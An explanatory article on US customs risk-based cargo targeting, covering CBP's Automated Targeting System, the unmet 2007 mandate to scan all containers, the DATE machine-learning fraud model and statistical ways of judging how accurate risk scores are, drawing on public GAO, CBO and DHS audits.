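# Risk-based cargo targeting and the mandate to scan every shipping container

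## What are risk-based targeting and 100 percent scanning?

Risk-based cargo targeting is a method of deciding which shipping containers to check at a border. A customs service collects data on every incoming shipment, uses the data to compute a risk score, and selects a few percent of the containers for X-ray imaging or a search by hand. The alternative is 100 percent scanning, in which every container goes through a scanner regardless of risk.

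US Customs and Border Protection (CBP), the agency that inspects cargo entering the United States, relies on targeting. Its scoring system, the Automated Targeting System (ATS), dates from 1999. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, fear that terrorists might ship a nuclear weapon in a container made cargo inspection a matter of national security. In 2007 Congress ordered that every US-bound container be scanned at a foreign port before loading. CBP has never carried out that order. The order has been disputed ever since, and the debate is needlessly hard to follow because officials, auditors and journalists use the same few terms and numbers to mean different things.

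### From the factory to the port gate

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, describes a container's route in *Supply Chain Security* (2012) and *Maritime Cargo Security* (2025). Workers at a foreign factory load the container with goods, such as furniture, and seal the doors. The companies involved may belong to the Customs Trade Partnership Against Terrorism, a voluntary programme whose members tighten their security in return for fewer examinations.

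At least 24 hours before loading, the ocean carrier must send U.S. Customs and Border Protection (CBP) its manifest, which describes each shipment, and the importer must file ten further items, such as the country of origin. CBP's Automated Targeting System (ATS) compares this information with intelligence and enforcement records and adds points for each warning sign its rules detect. The total determines whether the shipment is classed as low, medium or high risk. At this stage CBP knows only what the companies have declared about the shipment and what its own files contain about those companies.

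The container can first be examined at the foreign port, if that port takes part in the Container Security Initiative (CSI), under which CBP asks foreign customs services to examine high-risk containers before loading. GAO counted 61 such ports in September 2024, and they accounted for 72 percent of US-bound cargo by volume as of April 2022. If the furniture shipment's risk score is high, CBP typically asks the host country to run the container through radiation detectors and imaging equipment. If the scan raises concerns, CBP asks the host to open the container. If the host declines, CBP can issue a "do not load" order, or let the container sail and flag it for examination on arrival.

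More data arrive while the ship is at sea. Generally within 48 hours of leaving the last foreign port, the carrier must file a stow plan, which shows where each container sits on board. The carrier also sends messages that report each container's movements and whether it is full or empty. CBP then runs its analysis again, and it can use the stow plan to spot containers that are on the ship but not on any manifest. Coast Guard staff at CBP's National Targeting Center in Virginia told GAO that they often find such containers.

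At the US port, CBP images the high-risk containers that nobody scanned abroad and others that its officers pick. An officer checks each image for anomalies, such as a dense block where the manifest lists chairs. If something looks wrong, the container may go to a centralized examination station, where officers unload and search the cargo. They seize any contraband, and if they find none, they release the goods.

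The last check comes as the truck leaves the port and drives through a radiation portal monitor, which detects radiation coming from the container but makes no image. CBP's policy is that every container must pass through one, and in 2012 it told GAO that 99 percent did. A container of furniture with a low score can therefore travel from the factory to an American warehouse without any official seeing inside it, and the portal may be the only machine that checks it.

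### Screened, scanned, examined

Screening means assessing a shipment's risk from data about it, without looking inside the container. Scanning means passing the closed container through imaging or radiation equipment. Examination means checking the cargo itself, either by imaging or by opening the container. X-ray or gamma-ray imaging of a closed container is also called non-intrusive inspection.

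CBP can screen every container while examining only some of them. FreightWaves' *CBP says it reviews data on all incoming containers* quotes an agency statement from George W. Bush's presidency that CBP reviewed information on 100 percent of cargo, ruled out 94 percent of containers as potential threats before arrival, and inspected the remaining 6 percent. Critics took this as a boast of full coverage and an admission that 94 percent of containers went through unchecked, but the 100 percent refers to screening and the 6 percent to examination.

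Federal law also treats the two separately. The U.S. Code's *Screening and scanning of cargo containers* describes targeting in one subsection, which requires the Secretary of Homeland Security, whose department includes CBP, to ensure that every foreign container unloaded from a ship at a US seaport is screened and that every container identified as high-risk is scanned or searched. The next subsection contains the 2007 mandate, which bars any container from entering the country unless it has been scanned with both imaging and radiation detection equipment at a foreign port before loading.

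"Scanning" is more ambiguous than "screening" because it can mean either radiation detection or imaging. The Congressional Budget Office (CBO), which estimates the cost of policies for Congress, wrote in 2016 that CBP scans every container entering by sea or land. In that report, *Scanning and Imaging Shipping Containers Overseas*, CBO used "scanning" for radiation detection and "imaging" for taking X-ray pictures. GAO used "scanning" to mean imaging in 2012, when it estimated that CBP scanned about 4 percent of sea containers.

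"Examination" is also a broad term. CBP's definition, which GAO reproduces, includes a review of documents, so under it an officer who reads a bill of lading without inspecting the container has examined the shipment.

### How many containers, and what share of them

According to GAO, about 13.4 million containers arrived at US seaports in fiscal year 2011, and CBP imaged 4.13 percent of them, or roughly 550,000, against a goal of 3.80 percent. Not all of these had high risk scores. Officers can choose other containers at their discretion, and at all six targeting units GAO visited, the ports also examined some containers regardless of risk, such as every seventh one off a vessel. In 2016, CBO reported about 12 million containers a year and an imaging rate of about 5 percent.

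More recent official figures do not show what share of sea containers is imaged. The Department of Homeland Security's *Cargo Security and Examinations* (2019) puts arrivals at more than 11 million containers a year by sea, another 11 million by truck and 2.7 million by rail, but gives no imaging rate. In January 2026 Diane Sabatino, then a senior CBP official, told a House subcommittee that CBP had scanned over 17 million sea containers, rail cars and vehicles in fiscal 2025. *Smarter Borders, Safer Nation* (Sabatino 2026), her testimony, does not split the total, and much of it may well be cars and trucks at the Mexican border, where CBP has been adding drive-through imaging lanes. The gap is partly due to record-keeping. GAO reported the same month that CBP had not clearly defined its measures of inspection rate and container examination, or reported results for them.

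The trade press still repeats a figure in the old range. In *Mid-term money-saver*, Chirls wrote in 2026 that CBP "physically inspects only 3-5%" of containers at ports and that importers bear the cost. The same article reports that US ports handled nearly 52 million containers in 2025. Those figures imply that CBP inspects between 1.6 and 2.6 million containers a year, about three to five times the number it reported for 2011. It is more likely that the 52 million counts something else than that inspections rose this much.

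The counts may differ for several reasons. Ports usually measure traffic in twenty-foot equivalent units, so a standard forty-foot container counts as two. The shipping news site gCaptain reported 25.5 million inbound units for 2024, citing the industry tally Global Port Tracker. If nearly all were forty-foot containers, the number of actual boxes would be around 13 million, close to the official counts. A port's total may also include exports and empties, which CBP's import figures leave out. Some CBP figures also combine sea, road and rail. The agency's figure for a typical day in fiscal 2024 was 88,582 truck, rail and sea containers, or about 32 million a year, according to the Washington Examiner's *Tariffs, smuggling, and the US-Mexico border wall puts a lot on Customs*.

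A shipment is one lot of cargo from one shipper to one recipient. A large order that fills six containers may count as one shipment, and a single container may hold small shipments from a dozen exporters. ATS scores shipments, but the imaging equipment scans whole containers, so a percentage of shipments cannot be treated as a percentage of containers. When a suspicious shipment shares a container with others, the X-ray image shows all of them, although officers who open the container may search only the part that interests them.

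### What the inspectors are looking for

The mandate arose from fear that someone would smuggle a nuclear weapon in a shipping container. In 2012 GAO wrote that there had been no known case of anyone using a cargo container to transport a weapon of mass destruction, and that CBP officials thought an attempt relatively unlikely. But a single missed weapon could destroy a port city, so an average catch rate offers little reassurance.

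Drugs are a far more common find. Sabatino credits large imaging systems with intercepting 110,000 pounds of narcotics in fiscal 2025, a figure that again combines sea, rail and road. Most of the drugs that CBP seizes are found at land crossings on the Mexican border, but some arrive in shipping containers. In 2022 CBP and the Coast Guard seized 20,000 pounds of dried khat, a plant that is a controlled substance in the United States, from one container at Seattle. GAO found that drugs accounted for just under half of the security incidents involving members of the trusted-trader programme in fiscal 2020 to 2024. Each missed load of drugs does real but limited harm, and the total grows with every load missed, so catching a third of the loads is plainly better than catching a tenth.

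Importers also leave goods off the declaration or describe them wrongly, often to save duty. One such container costs the Treasury only some money, so customs can tolerate many misses. Random selection, which picks shipments by chance regardless of their risk score, gives a reasonable estimate of how much goes undetected, though it would be almost useless for finding a lone weapon. CBP runs a random selection programme to measure compliance with trade and security rules.

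### What rarity does to a risk score

The share of all items that contain what the inspector is looking for is the base rate. Suppose, with invented figures, that 100,000 containers arrive and 100 of them hold drugs. The base rate is 0.1 percent. Suppose also that the score sorts them like this:

| | Drugs inside | No drugs inside | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marked high risk | 40 | 3,996 | 4,036 |
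| Not marked | 60 | 95,904 | 95,964 |
| Total | 100 | 99,900 | 100,000 |

The true positive rate is the share of items containing a threat that the score marks as high risk, which here is 40 out of 100, or 40 percent. The false positive rate is the share of items without a threat that the score marks as high risk, which here is 3,996 out of 99,900, or 4 percent. CBP judges ATS by the same two rates, but it can calculate them only for shipments it has examined.

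If officers search all 4,036 marked containers and miss nothing, they find drugs in 40 of them, about one in a hundred. If they picked the same number at random, they would expect to find drugs in about four. The score is therefore ten times better than chance, but about 99 of every 100 containers it marks have no drugs, and most of the drugs are in containers it doesn't mark. These facts are consistent, but people who argue about targeting tend to quote only the one that supports their position.

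If one of the 12 million containers in a year held a nuclear device and the two rates stayed the same, the score would flag about 480,000 harmless containers. It would have a 40 percent chance of flagging the device, and an officer would still have to recognise it on the screen.

### The two cases

Supporters of targeting argue that inspection capacity is limited. Twelve million containers a year is nearly 1,400 an hour around the clock, and almost all of them hold what the manifest lists. Time an officer spends on a routine container from a known importer can't be spent on a suspicious one, and delays cost traders money. Speaking for CBP, Sabatino argues that advance data let the agency focus its resources on the highest-priority threats while lawful goods keep moving. Capacity can grow, however. CBP aims to scan 70 percent of commercial vehicles at land crossings on the Mexican border by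 the end of fiscal 2026, a share that would seem very high at a seaport.

Supporters of full scanning argue that preventing a rare catastrophe should not depend on a risk score based so heavily on what shippers declare. GAO reported in 2004 that terrorism experts, traders and CBP inspectors considered the manifest among the least reliable or useful kinds of information for targeting. CBP has since added ten data items from importers and stow plans and status messages from carriers. It can cross-check this information, but the companies still supply it. Anyone able to obtain a nuclear weapon could presumably also find an importer with a good record and prepare paperwork that raises no suspicion. The radiation portal at the gate is weak protection against such a person because shielding can block radiation. An X-ray image may show the shielding, so the mandate requires both machines. It requires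 scanning abroad because, as CBO points out, a weapon could go off in a US port before anyone there had scanned it.

The Congressional Budget Office expected that imaging more containers would raise the chance of detecting a nuclear weapon in one. But it could not say how much this would reduce smuggling overall, because smugglers could instead use trucks, trains, tunnels, private yachts or aircraft.

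## How does a customs risk score pick containers for inspection?

The Automated Targeting System (ATS) scores every cargo shipment bound for the United States by adding up points. The score alone does not determine which containers get an X-ray. Officers at all six CBP port targeting units that GAO visited for its 2012 audit said they started from the score and based their decisions on further research.

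### What the system knows about a shipment

ATS combines the companies' filings and CBP's own files into one record per shipment. The carrier's manifest is made up of bills of lading, which describe the goods, the voyage and the terms of carriage. The importer's ten data items cover the goods and the companies that handle them.

The carrier sends its stow plan and container status messages later than these filings because both describe what happens during and after loading. GAO explained in 2025 that a carrier must send a status message, such as a report that a crane has unloaded the container, within 24 hours of entering it in its own tracking system. The requirement covers only messages that the carrier creates or collects.

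CBP's own files supply violation histories, intelligence reports and the names of known or suspected terrorists. They also include rankings of countries by the risk that terrorists or drug smugglers would ship cargo from or through them, which a CBP intelligence office produced in 2008. CBP turned the rankings into scores and added the terrorism scores to ATS in 2008 and the narcotics scores in 2009.

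New data affect the score only after CBP writes rules that use them. CBP introduced the importer's ten items in January 2009 but did not fully build them into its targeting criteria until early 2011.

### Rules and weights

A rule is a test that ATS applies to the record. *Cargo Targeting and Examinations*, a 2010 audit by the DHS Office of Inspector General, reproduces CBP's list of the risk factors behind the rules: how familiar the parties are, the route and addresses, any history of violations, intelligence, and high-risk commodities. According to the system's *Privacy Impact Assessment*, a public document on how ATS uses personal data, CBP draws its patterns from officers' experience, trends in suspicious activity, law enforcement cases and raw intelligence. The assessment gives the example of a rule that checks whether a commodity rarely comes from the country listed on the paperwork.

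CBP writes strategic rules for general threats and for relationships between pieces of data, within one record or across several. It writes tactical rules for specific intelligence, and these usually search for particular entries, such as the name of a freight company that an informant has identified. CBP tests strategic rules repeatedly, but it can generally update a tactical rule quickly enough to act on a tip.

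The maritime national security weight set is the group of rules that check sea cargo for signs of terrorist or other suspicious activity. Each rule has a weight, the number of points ATS adds when the rule's warning sign is present. Some rules check for parties who match known terrorists or past violators, and others check for missing information, such as an address.

### A worked example

The Department of Homeland Security treats details of ATS as sensitive, and GAO's public report does not give its weights. The four rules, their weights and the two shipments below are therefore invented.

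| Rule | Weight | Chairs | Ceramic tiles |
|---|---|---|---|
| The importer has not bought from this supplier before | 30 | 0 | 30 |
| These goods rarely come from this country | 40 | 0 | 40 |
| An address is missing | 20 | 0 | 20 |
| A party to the shipment has broken customs law before | 50 | 50 | 0 |
| **Score** | | **50** | **90** |

If the threshold for high risk is 80, the tiles are above it and the chairs are below it, even though the chairs are the only shipment that involves a known offender. Adding points lets several weak signs outweigh one strong sign, which is useful against smugglers who have no record.

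Adding points can also count the same fact twice. An importer who starts buying tiles from an unusual country is almost certainly buying from a new supplier too, so a single business decision adds 70 points under two rules. CBP can correct for this by adjusting weights or writing a strategic rule for the combination.

The score is also only as reliable as the paperwork. If the tile importer supplies the missing address, the score falls to 70 and the shipment is no longer rated high risk. That is reasonable if a clerk forgot the address, but a smuggler can lower the score the same way.

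### What moving the threshold does

Suppose that 10,000 shipments arrive at a port in a week and that their scores fall as follows. These figures are invented too.

| Threshold for high risk | Shipments at or above it | Share of all shipments |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 60 | 0.6% |
| 80 | 170 | 1.7% |
| 60 | 450 | 4.5% |
| 40 | 1,300 | 13% |

If the port has staff and equipment for 200 examinations a week, a threshold of 80 leaves room for 30 that officers choose themselves. A threshold of 60 would require more than twice the port's capacity. A threshold of 100 would leave plenty of spare capacity, but the tiles, which scored 90, would no longer count as high risk even though nothing about them had changed.

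The share at 80 matches the 1.7 percent found in real shipments. The DHS Office of Inspector General applied a threshold score to 20,973,589 shipments that entered the country between October 2006 and March 2008 and rated 362,179 of them high risk, or about 660 a day. Seven ports handled nearly three-quarters of these shipments, so a small change in the threshold could add a lot of work at a few ports.

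CBP can also change how many shipments ATS marks as high risk by changing the rules. In 2007 it made 22 rule changes and switched off several rules. After one set of updates, ATS marked fewer shipments as high risk, and officers did not choose enough others to make up the difference. CBP gave this as one reason it missed its target for the share of sea containers scanned in fiscal 2008.

CBP considers the workload before it adopts a new set of weights. For the version it introduced in early 2011, it designed five alternatives and assessed how many shipments each would mark as high risk. CBP could use these counts to estimate how busy its officers would be, but it would have needed a separate test of accuracy to learn which version was best at finding dangerous cargo.

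### What officers do with the score

CBP policy requires officers to review the data on every medium-risk and high-risk shipment. They must also hold each high-risk shipment for examination unless research or further information resolves the concern. CBP allows waivers but tells officers to use them judiciously and to have reasons they can state. It also expects officers to select low-risk and medium-risk shipments at their discretion.

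An officer usually has several ways to check a suspicious record. ATS shows which rules added points. A web search may show whether an address belongs to a warehouse or a private house. A commercial database lists a company's locations, corporate officers and assets such as registered vehicles, and a State Department database holds visa and passport details for foreigners involved in the shipment. The officer may find that a medium score came from a clerical error and let the shipment go. The officer may also hold a low-risk shipment because it resembles a recent seizure.

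Officers also search ATS directly, for example to find every shipment of one commodity or from one country. Five of the six units GAO visited used such searches to make sure someone reviewed every shipment before arrival, regardless of its score. About 38,000 shipments entered the United States on an average day in 2006 to 2008, so most of those reviews were presumably short.

Officers can leave notes in ATS for colleagues elsewhere. A unit in Houston handles cargo for its region, while staff at the National Targeting Center search nationwide every day for shipments that might contain weapons. The center's staff can also consult classified databases that port officers may not have.

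CBP officers disagree about whether to automate more of this work. Those GAO interviewed were generally satisfied with ATS, and some said it helped them focus on the shipments that mattered. But officers at one unit worried that more automation would make less use of what they knew about the cargo at their port. In an earlier audit, officials at several ports told GAO that nothing could replace a well-trained officer, while others pointed out that computers are better at handling vast numbers of shipments. Both views are plausible, because an officer may know that a local importer always leaves a box blank but cannot compare 38,000 records a day.

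Records of officers' decisions have been incomplete. In a sample of 391 high-risk shipments at seven ports, the DHS Office of Inspector General found 57 for which CBP could not produce an image, log or note showing that officers had examined the shipment or waived the examination. The audit reports this as 17 percent, but 57 of 391 is 14.6 percent. Of the 57 cases, 48 came before CBP changed its policy in May 2007.

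Officers may have examined a container even if there is no record of it. CBP blamed the missing records on corrupted software, limited storage and officers who failed to record their work. Poor records can still make later scores less reliable, because CBP uses the results of past examinations to revise its rules.

### How trusted traders get lower scores

Companies can improve their chances of a low score by joining the Customs Trade Partnership Against Terrorism. CBP first checks an applicant's compliance with customs law and history of violations. If the company's security measures meet the minimum standard, CBP certifies it and is then supposed to visit within a year to validate that the measures are in place. For an importer, CBP must also visit at least one foreign partner in its supply chain. CBP reviews each member's eligibility every year and is supposed to repeat the full validation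 every four years.

GAO reported that ATS is more likely to classify members' shipments as low risk. One simple way to do this would be to give membership a negative weight. If membership took 25 points off in the invented example, the tiles would score 65 instead of 90 and fall below the threshold of 80, even with the same importer, supplier and missing address.

The argument for lowering a validated company's risk score is that CBP has seen how the company works, which is better evidence than a form. The lower score also frees officers to look at companies they know less about. But CBP validates the company and its partners, while a smuggler needs access to only one container. A dishonest warehouse worker at a validated company can exploit its lower score. Officers can still select the company's containers, so the lower score makes an examination less likely but doesn't rule it out.

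CBP extends some of this trust to other countries' programmes. By 2012 it had signed mutual recognition arrangements with New Zealand, Canada, Jordan, Japan, South Korea and the European Union. Under these arrangements, one customs service may accept another's checks on a company instead of doing its own.

GAO found in 2017 that problems with the programme's data made it harder for CBP to tell how far members were receiving their benefits. CBP has since acted on GAO's recommendations.

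### Using the score before loading

At ports in the Container Security Initiative (CSI), CBP can act on a high score before the container leaves for the United States. Its staff may try to clear up discrepancies in the paperwork before they ask the host country for a scan. They can only request this scan, whereas CBP officers in a US port must hold any shipment with a high score.

Some of this work takes place in the United States, where CSI staff at the National Targeting Center target cargo remotely for high-volume ports and look into leads for the teams overseas. Officers at US ports also review shipments before loading. If neither an examination at a CSI port nor further information resolves a serious concern, these officers can ask the center to approve an order that keeps the container off the ship.

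When CBP chooses foreign ports for CSI, it must also consider the Coast Guard's assessments of their antiterrorism measures. GAO found in 2023 that the Coast Guard was not sharing those findings with CBP. The Coast Guard began sharing them in June of that year.

### Red, yellow and green lanes

Many other customs services sort import declarations into coloured lanes. Usually, officers release goods in the green lane without a check, review the documents for goods in the yellow lane, and physically inspect goods in the red lane. Some services add a blue lane, in which they release the goods at once and audit the importer later.

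The colours describe what officers will do, while CBP's low, medium and high ratings describe how risky the shipment looks. In practice the two schemes are similar. Officers at US ports review the data on a medium-risk shipment, much as officers elsewhere do for a yellow one, and normally examine a high-risk shipment.

Many of these services run on ASYCUDA, a customs management system designed by the United Nations. Kim, Tsai and colleagues (2020) reported in *DATE* that more than 90 countries used it and that it supports simple rules for detecting fraud. As with ATS, people have to write those rules.

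### Scores learned from past inspections

Customs officers can read hand-written rules and explain them to importers. But Kim and colleagues argue that such rules depend on expert opinion, take a lot of work to maintain and fail when fraudsters change their behaviour. A computer can instead derive the score from the results of earlier inspections. Their model, also called DATE, was an early attempt to do this with modern machine learning. They developed it with Nigeria's customs service and the World Customs Organization (WCO), the intergovernmental body for customs services.

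The data consisted of about 1.9 million Nigerian import declarations from 2013 to 2017. Each listed the importer, broker, country, tariff code, quantity, weight, declared value and tax. DATE is designed to detect importers who understate the value of their goods or misstate their type or origin to save duty. It is not designed to find undeclared goods, so its purpose differs from that of the ATS security rules.

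Nigeria was an unusually good place to train such a model because its customs service inspected nearly every import. Officers had checked whether almost every declaration in the data was honest, and found 3.83 percent to be dishonest.

DATE works in three steps. It first builds 100 small decision trees from the past declarations. Each tree sorts a declaration using up to four yes-or-no questions, such as whether the goods weigh more than 100 kilograms, and the answers lead to one of the tree's end points. Each path to an end point is a rule, so every new declaration matches 100 rules, one from each tree.

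The second step decides how much each rule should count. In ATS a rule has one assigned weight. In DATE the weight depends on the importer and on the kind of goods, so a rule about price per kilogram can count for more with used cars than with cement. The model gives each rule *i* a number *aᵢ* and converts it into a weight:

*wᵢ* = exp(*aᵢ*) / Σⱼ exp(*aⱼ*)

The weights are always positive and add up to 1. WCO (2020) compared this weighting to how the head of a targeting centre might treat reports from 100 analysts, giving most attention to those who know the importer and the goods.

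In the third step the model makes two predictions, the probability of fraud and the extra tax that an inspection would bring in. It learns both together by minimising a combined error:

total error = fraud error + 10 × revenue error + a penalty for large parameters

Customs can then rank declarations by either prediction and inspect from the top of the list.

Kim and colleagues trained the model on declarations from 2013 to 2016, then had it rank 276,440 declarations from 2017, of which 2.24 percent were fraudulent. The table shows what customs would have found by inspecting the top 1 percent of each ranking. XGBoost is a widely used decision-tree program.

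| Ranking | Inspected declarations that were fraudulent | Share of all fraud found | Share of all recoverable revenue found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest declared value | 2.8% | 1.2% | 15.2% |
| Importers with the worst record | 11.4% | 5.1% | 4.4% |
| XGBoost | 90.0% | 40.2% | 24.6% |
| DATE, by probability of fraud | 92.7% | 41.3% | 45.0% |
| DATE, by expected revenue | 82.3% | 36.6% | 49.3% |

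The paper's summary gives 92.7 percent precision and 49.3 percent of revenue together, but they come from two different rankings, and customs would have to choose between them. Inspecting the 1 percent of declarations that DATE ranks highest finds 41.3 percent of the fraud. That is close to the maximum of about 45 percent that a perfect ranking could have found, since 2.24 percent of declarations were fraudulent. Inspecting the top 10 percent finds 90 percent of the fraud, but only a fifth of those inspections find any.

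The table also shows that most of the improvement in precision came from using machine learning at all. XGBoost already reached 90 percent, and DATE added less than three points. DATE's main advantage was in revenue, where it found almost twice as much as XGBoost. Much of that came from what the model had learned about particular importers and goods. When Kim and colleagues removed this information from the later stages of the model, the share of revenue found fell from 45.0 to 27.9 percent.

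A more serious problem with the data is that, because of a technical fault, the fraudulent records held the values customs had corrected after inspection instead of those importers had first declared. The average value in these records was 66 percent higher than in a typical one, which may have given the model a clue it would not have at a real border. Kim and colleagues tried to allow for this by multiplying the values by 0.6, or by a random number close to it, and precision stayed above 92 percent. But importers do not all understate by similar amounts, and some change the tariff code instead of the price, so the test is reassuring but does not replace the original declarations.

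The model's precision was 100 percent for importers with no earlier records and only 73 percent for those with more than 250, which gives some reason for caution. Kim and colleagues suggest that fraudsters may register under new names to escape their past, which would explain why new importers commit more fraud. It is less clear why the model is so much more precise for new importers than for established ones, and the corrected values may be part of the reason.

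A trial on live imports would avoid this problem, and Nigeria began one at Tin Can and Onne ports in March 2020. The plan was first to compare the model's predictions with inspection results, then to show officers the predictions before inspections, and finally to inspect less. The WCO announced the trial that May without giving results. It also said the model did well at low inspection rates, but the published test used training data from a country that inspected nearly everything.

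Most customs services don't inspect every import. Kim and colleagues cite anecdotal reports that developed economies can inspect no more than 5 percent of imports, so their officers never learn whether the rest were fraudulent. The Institute for Basic Science in South Korea, where several of DATE's developers worked, later added exploration strategies to help the model keep up with changes in fraud.

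### What customs services have added since

Learned scores existed in customs before DATE. By 2020 South Korea had added an AI-based risk module to its clearance system. Brazil's tax authority had a system, SISAM, that estimated the likelihood of different errors in a declaration and produced a report for the auditor. In 2016 New Zealand set up a unit to analyse data on cargo, passengers and mail for risks including undervaluation and drug imports.

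Slides on customs modernisation published in 2025 by APEC, the Asia-Pacific economic forum, present machine learning as a way to improve threat detection and risk assessment in the United States, but they set out an aim and do not name a working model. According to GovWin's *DHS Artificial Intelligence Efforts Sustain Momentum and Funding*, a market-research summary, CBP's budget for fiscal 2026 includes an increase of $732,000 for AI to improve its models for targeting drug smuggling, which implies that CBP already had such models. The same budget provides far more, $137 million, for a national imaging platform that will, among other things, give AI models access to scan data.

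## How well does the risk score find prohibited cargo?

CBP has tested its risk score against the results of its own examinations, and GAO published the outcome in 2012. Of the shipments in which officers found a potential threat between summer 2011 and spring 2012, 6.3 percent had been scored as high risk, compared with 3.6 percent of the examined shipments in which they found no threat. By these figures, the score did only modestly better than chance.

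The 6.3 percent is a true positive rate, meaning the share of threats that were rated high-risk. GAO's short summary of the audit wrongly describes it as the percentage of high-risk shipments that contain a threat, which would be about one in sixteen. The definitions in the full report rule this out. So does arithmetic, because the percentages of high-risk shipments with and without a threat would have to add up to 100, and the reported figures do not.

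### Ten thousand examined shipments

GAO published the two rates without the numbers of shipments behind them. Assume that officers examined 10,000 shipments and that 1 percent of these, or 100, held a potential threat. The published rates then give this result:

| | Threat found | No threat found | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marked high risk | 6 | 356 | 362 |
| Not marked | 94 | 9,544 | 9,638 |
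| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

About 1.7 percent of the marked shipments held a threat, compared with 1.0 percent of the others. Officers found six threats among the 362 marked shipments. They would have expected to find three or four if they had picked 362 of the 10,000 shipments at random.

The 1 percent base rate is an assumption, but the comparison hardly depends on it. If the base rate were 0.1 percent, about 0.17 percent of the marked shipments would contain a threat, still about 1.75 times the average.

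The odds ratio allows a comparison that does not depend on the base rate. The odds of a high-risk mark were 6.3 to 93.7 for a shipment with a threat and 3.6 to 96.4 for a shipment without one. Dividing the first by the second gives an odds ratio of about 1.8. A score no better than chance would have a ratio of 1, while the invented score in the first section, with rates of 40 and 4 percent, has a ratio of 16.

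A low true positive rate can result from a strict threshold, since even a good score marks few threats if it marks few shipments. CBP explained in its reply to the DHS Office of Inspector General's 2010 audit that its analysts allow for this by drawing a receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, which plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate at every possible threshold. The figures of 6.3 and 3.6 percent are one point on such a curve, so they do not show how many more threats CBP would catch, or how many more harmless shipments it would stop, if it lowered the threshold.

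The missing numbers also make it hard to tell how much of the difference is luck. If officers found 100 threats and six had a high score, the 95 percent confidence interval for the true positive rate is about 2 to 13 percent. That range includes 3.6 percent, so the score might have been no better than chance. If they found 1,000 threats and 63 had a high score, the interval is about 5 to 8 percent, which excludes 3.6 percent, so luck is an unlikely explanation.

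### What counted as a threat

CBP had never found a weapon of mass destruction in a container, so it had no real cases to test the score against. In 2005 it hired a consulting firm to devise a substitute. The firm defined "proxy positive" shipments, whose materials or behaviour it believed resembled those of a terrorist shipment in physical attributes, magnitude and intent. CBP later developed a partly automated method for identifying these shipments from examination results stored in as many as six databases.

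The 6.3 percent therefore measures how well the score finds proxies. GAO pointed out that nobody could validate the proxies, because there were no terrorist shipments to compare them with. The score might do better than that against a real plot, for example if intelligence about the people involved triggered a tactical rule. It might also do worse, because someone shipping a nuclear weapon would probably take more care over the paperwork than an ordinary smuggler.

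CBP officials recognised the problem. In 2012 their working groups were drafting a new definition of "national security", which officials planned to use to revise the list of finds that count as threats. Revising the list can change the true positive rate even if every rule and weight stays the same.

GAO concluded that the previous weight set could not be meaningfully compared with its replacement because CBP used different methods to assess them. The previous set had a true positive rate of about 20 percent from the end of fiscal 2009 through fiscal 2010, while the rate for its replacement was generally below 10 percent. GAO also did not publish a false positive rate for the previous set, which may have caught more threats simply by marking more shipments.

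### Only examined shipments count

Both published rates leave out the threats in unexamined containers, because nobody learns what those containers held. This is called the selective labels problem.

The examined shipments are also unrepresentative of arriving shipments, because officers must normally examine high-risk shipments and can let most others go. In January 2015 GAO reported that ATS had rated less than 1 percent of arriving sea shipments as high risk in fiscal 2009 to 2013. Among examined shipments in 2011–12, the share was around 3.6 percent.

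To see how this affects the rates, suppose CBP examines every high-risk shipment and a random 4 percent of the rest. The 10,000 examined shipments in the example would then come from about 241,000 arrivals.

| | Examined shipments | All arrivals |
|---|---|---|
| Threats | 100 | about 2,350 |
| Threats marked high risk | 6 | 6 |
| True positive rate | 6.3% | 0.3% |
| False positive rate | 3.6% | 0.15% |
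| Odds ratio | 1.8 | 1.8 |

Under these assumptions, the score marks only about 0.3 percent of all arriving threats. The true positive rate falls so far because officers examine every high-scoring threat but only one in 25 of the others. The odds ratio stays the same because random selection reduces the numbers of unmarked threats and unmarked harmless shipments by the same factor.

Whatever the base rate, the published figures imply that more than 93 percent of examined shipments did not have a high score. Officers choose many of these shipments by judgement, and those should contain more threats than a random selection would.

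The published figures can make the score look worse than it is, because they compare it with a mixture of officers' judgement and routine checks, which is a harder test than comparing it with random selection. If the other examined shipments were twice as likely to hold a threat as unmarked shipments in general, the odds ratio for all arrivals would be about 3.6 instead of 1.8. If they were three times as likely, it would be about 5.4.

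Waivers can have the opposite effect, because a harmless high-risk shipment is not counted in the false positive rate if officers waive its examination. The effect is probably small, since GAO found that officers left less than 10 percent of high-risk shipments unexamined, including those they waived. Even if the share were 10 percent and all of those shipments were harmless, counting them would reduce the odds ratio only from 1.8 to about 1.6.

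How thoroughly officers search also matters, because a shipment counts as harmless if they miss the threat in it. In 2010 the DHS Office of Inspector General found that officers were still using a 1999 guide to drug searches and relying on their own judgement about how much cargo to check. If officers search more carefully when they see a high score, they will find more of the threats in those shipments, and the score will look more accurate than it is.

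The effect of officers' judgement could easily outweigh that of the waivers, so the score may well be better than an odds ratio of 1.8 suggests. But how much to correct the ratio depends on how good the officers are, which the published figures don't show.

### Finds that did not depend on a high score

Under the weight set, 93.7 percent of the threats in CBP's test scored as medium or low risk. Officers had found every threat in the test, so this figure is not the share of threats that got past CBP. In the example, 94 of the 100 finds came from examinations done for some reason other than a high score.

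The figure therefore measures how well the high-risk mark works, not the whole targeting process. The score may have helped officers make some of those 94 finds, since a medium score could have drawn their attention to the shipment.

Even when targeting works, the inspection can fail. GAO's *Homeland Security* (2004) describes two tests that ABC News carried out in 2002 and 2003 without CBP's knowledge. ABC sealed depleted uranium in a lead-lined pipe, packed the pipe in a suitcase and shipped it in a container. Both times CBP selected the container for inspection, but officers saw nothing unusual in the gamma-ray image and did not open the container.

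Two tests are too few to establish a success rate, but they show why selection and detection need to be measured separately. If CBP selects 40 percent of the containers that hold contraband and its officers recognise the contraband in half of those, it catches 20 percent overall. Better scoring can raise the share of these containers that CBP selects without improving how often officers recognise the contraband inside.

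### What a random sample adds

Examining randomly chosen shipments shows how common threats are among shipments that neither the score nor an officer flagged. In 2004 GAO argued for including such examinations in any targeting programme because they can catch some of what the model misses and provide a standard for judging it.

CBP already examines most high-risk shipments, so it can learn the most by sampling from the rest. As an invented example, suppose 10 million shipments arrive in a year and 50,000 have a high score. Officers examine all 50,000 and find threats in 1,000, or 2 percent. They also examine a random 10,000 of the remaining 9.95 million and find threats in 20, or 0.2 percent.

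If 0.2 percent of the remaining shipments hold threats, that adds about 19,900 threats. The score then flags 1,000 of 20,900 threats, a true positive rate of about 5 percent. CBP would learn that examining a high-risk shipment is ten times as likely to find a threat as examining a random one, and that the score misses about 95 percent of threats. It could not calculate either figure from the high-risk examinations alone.

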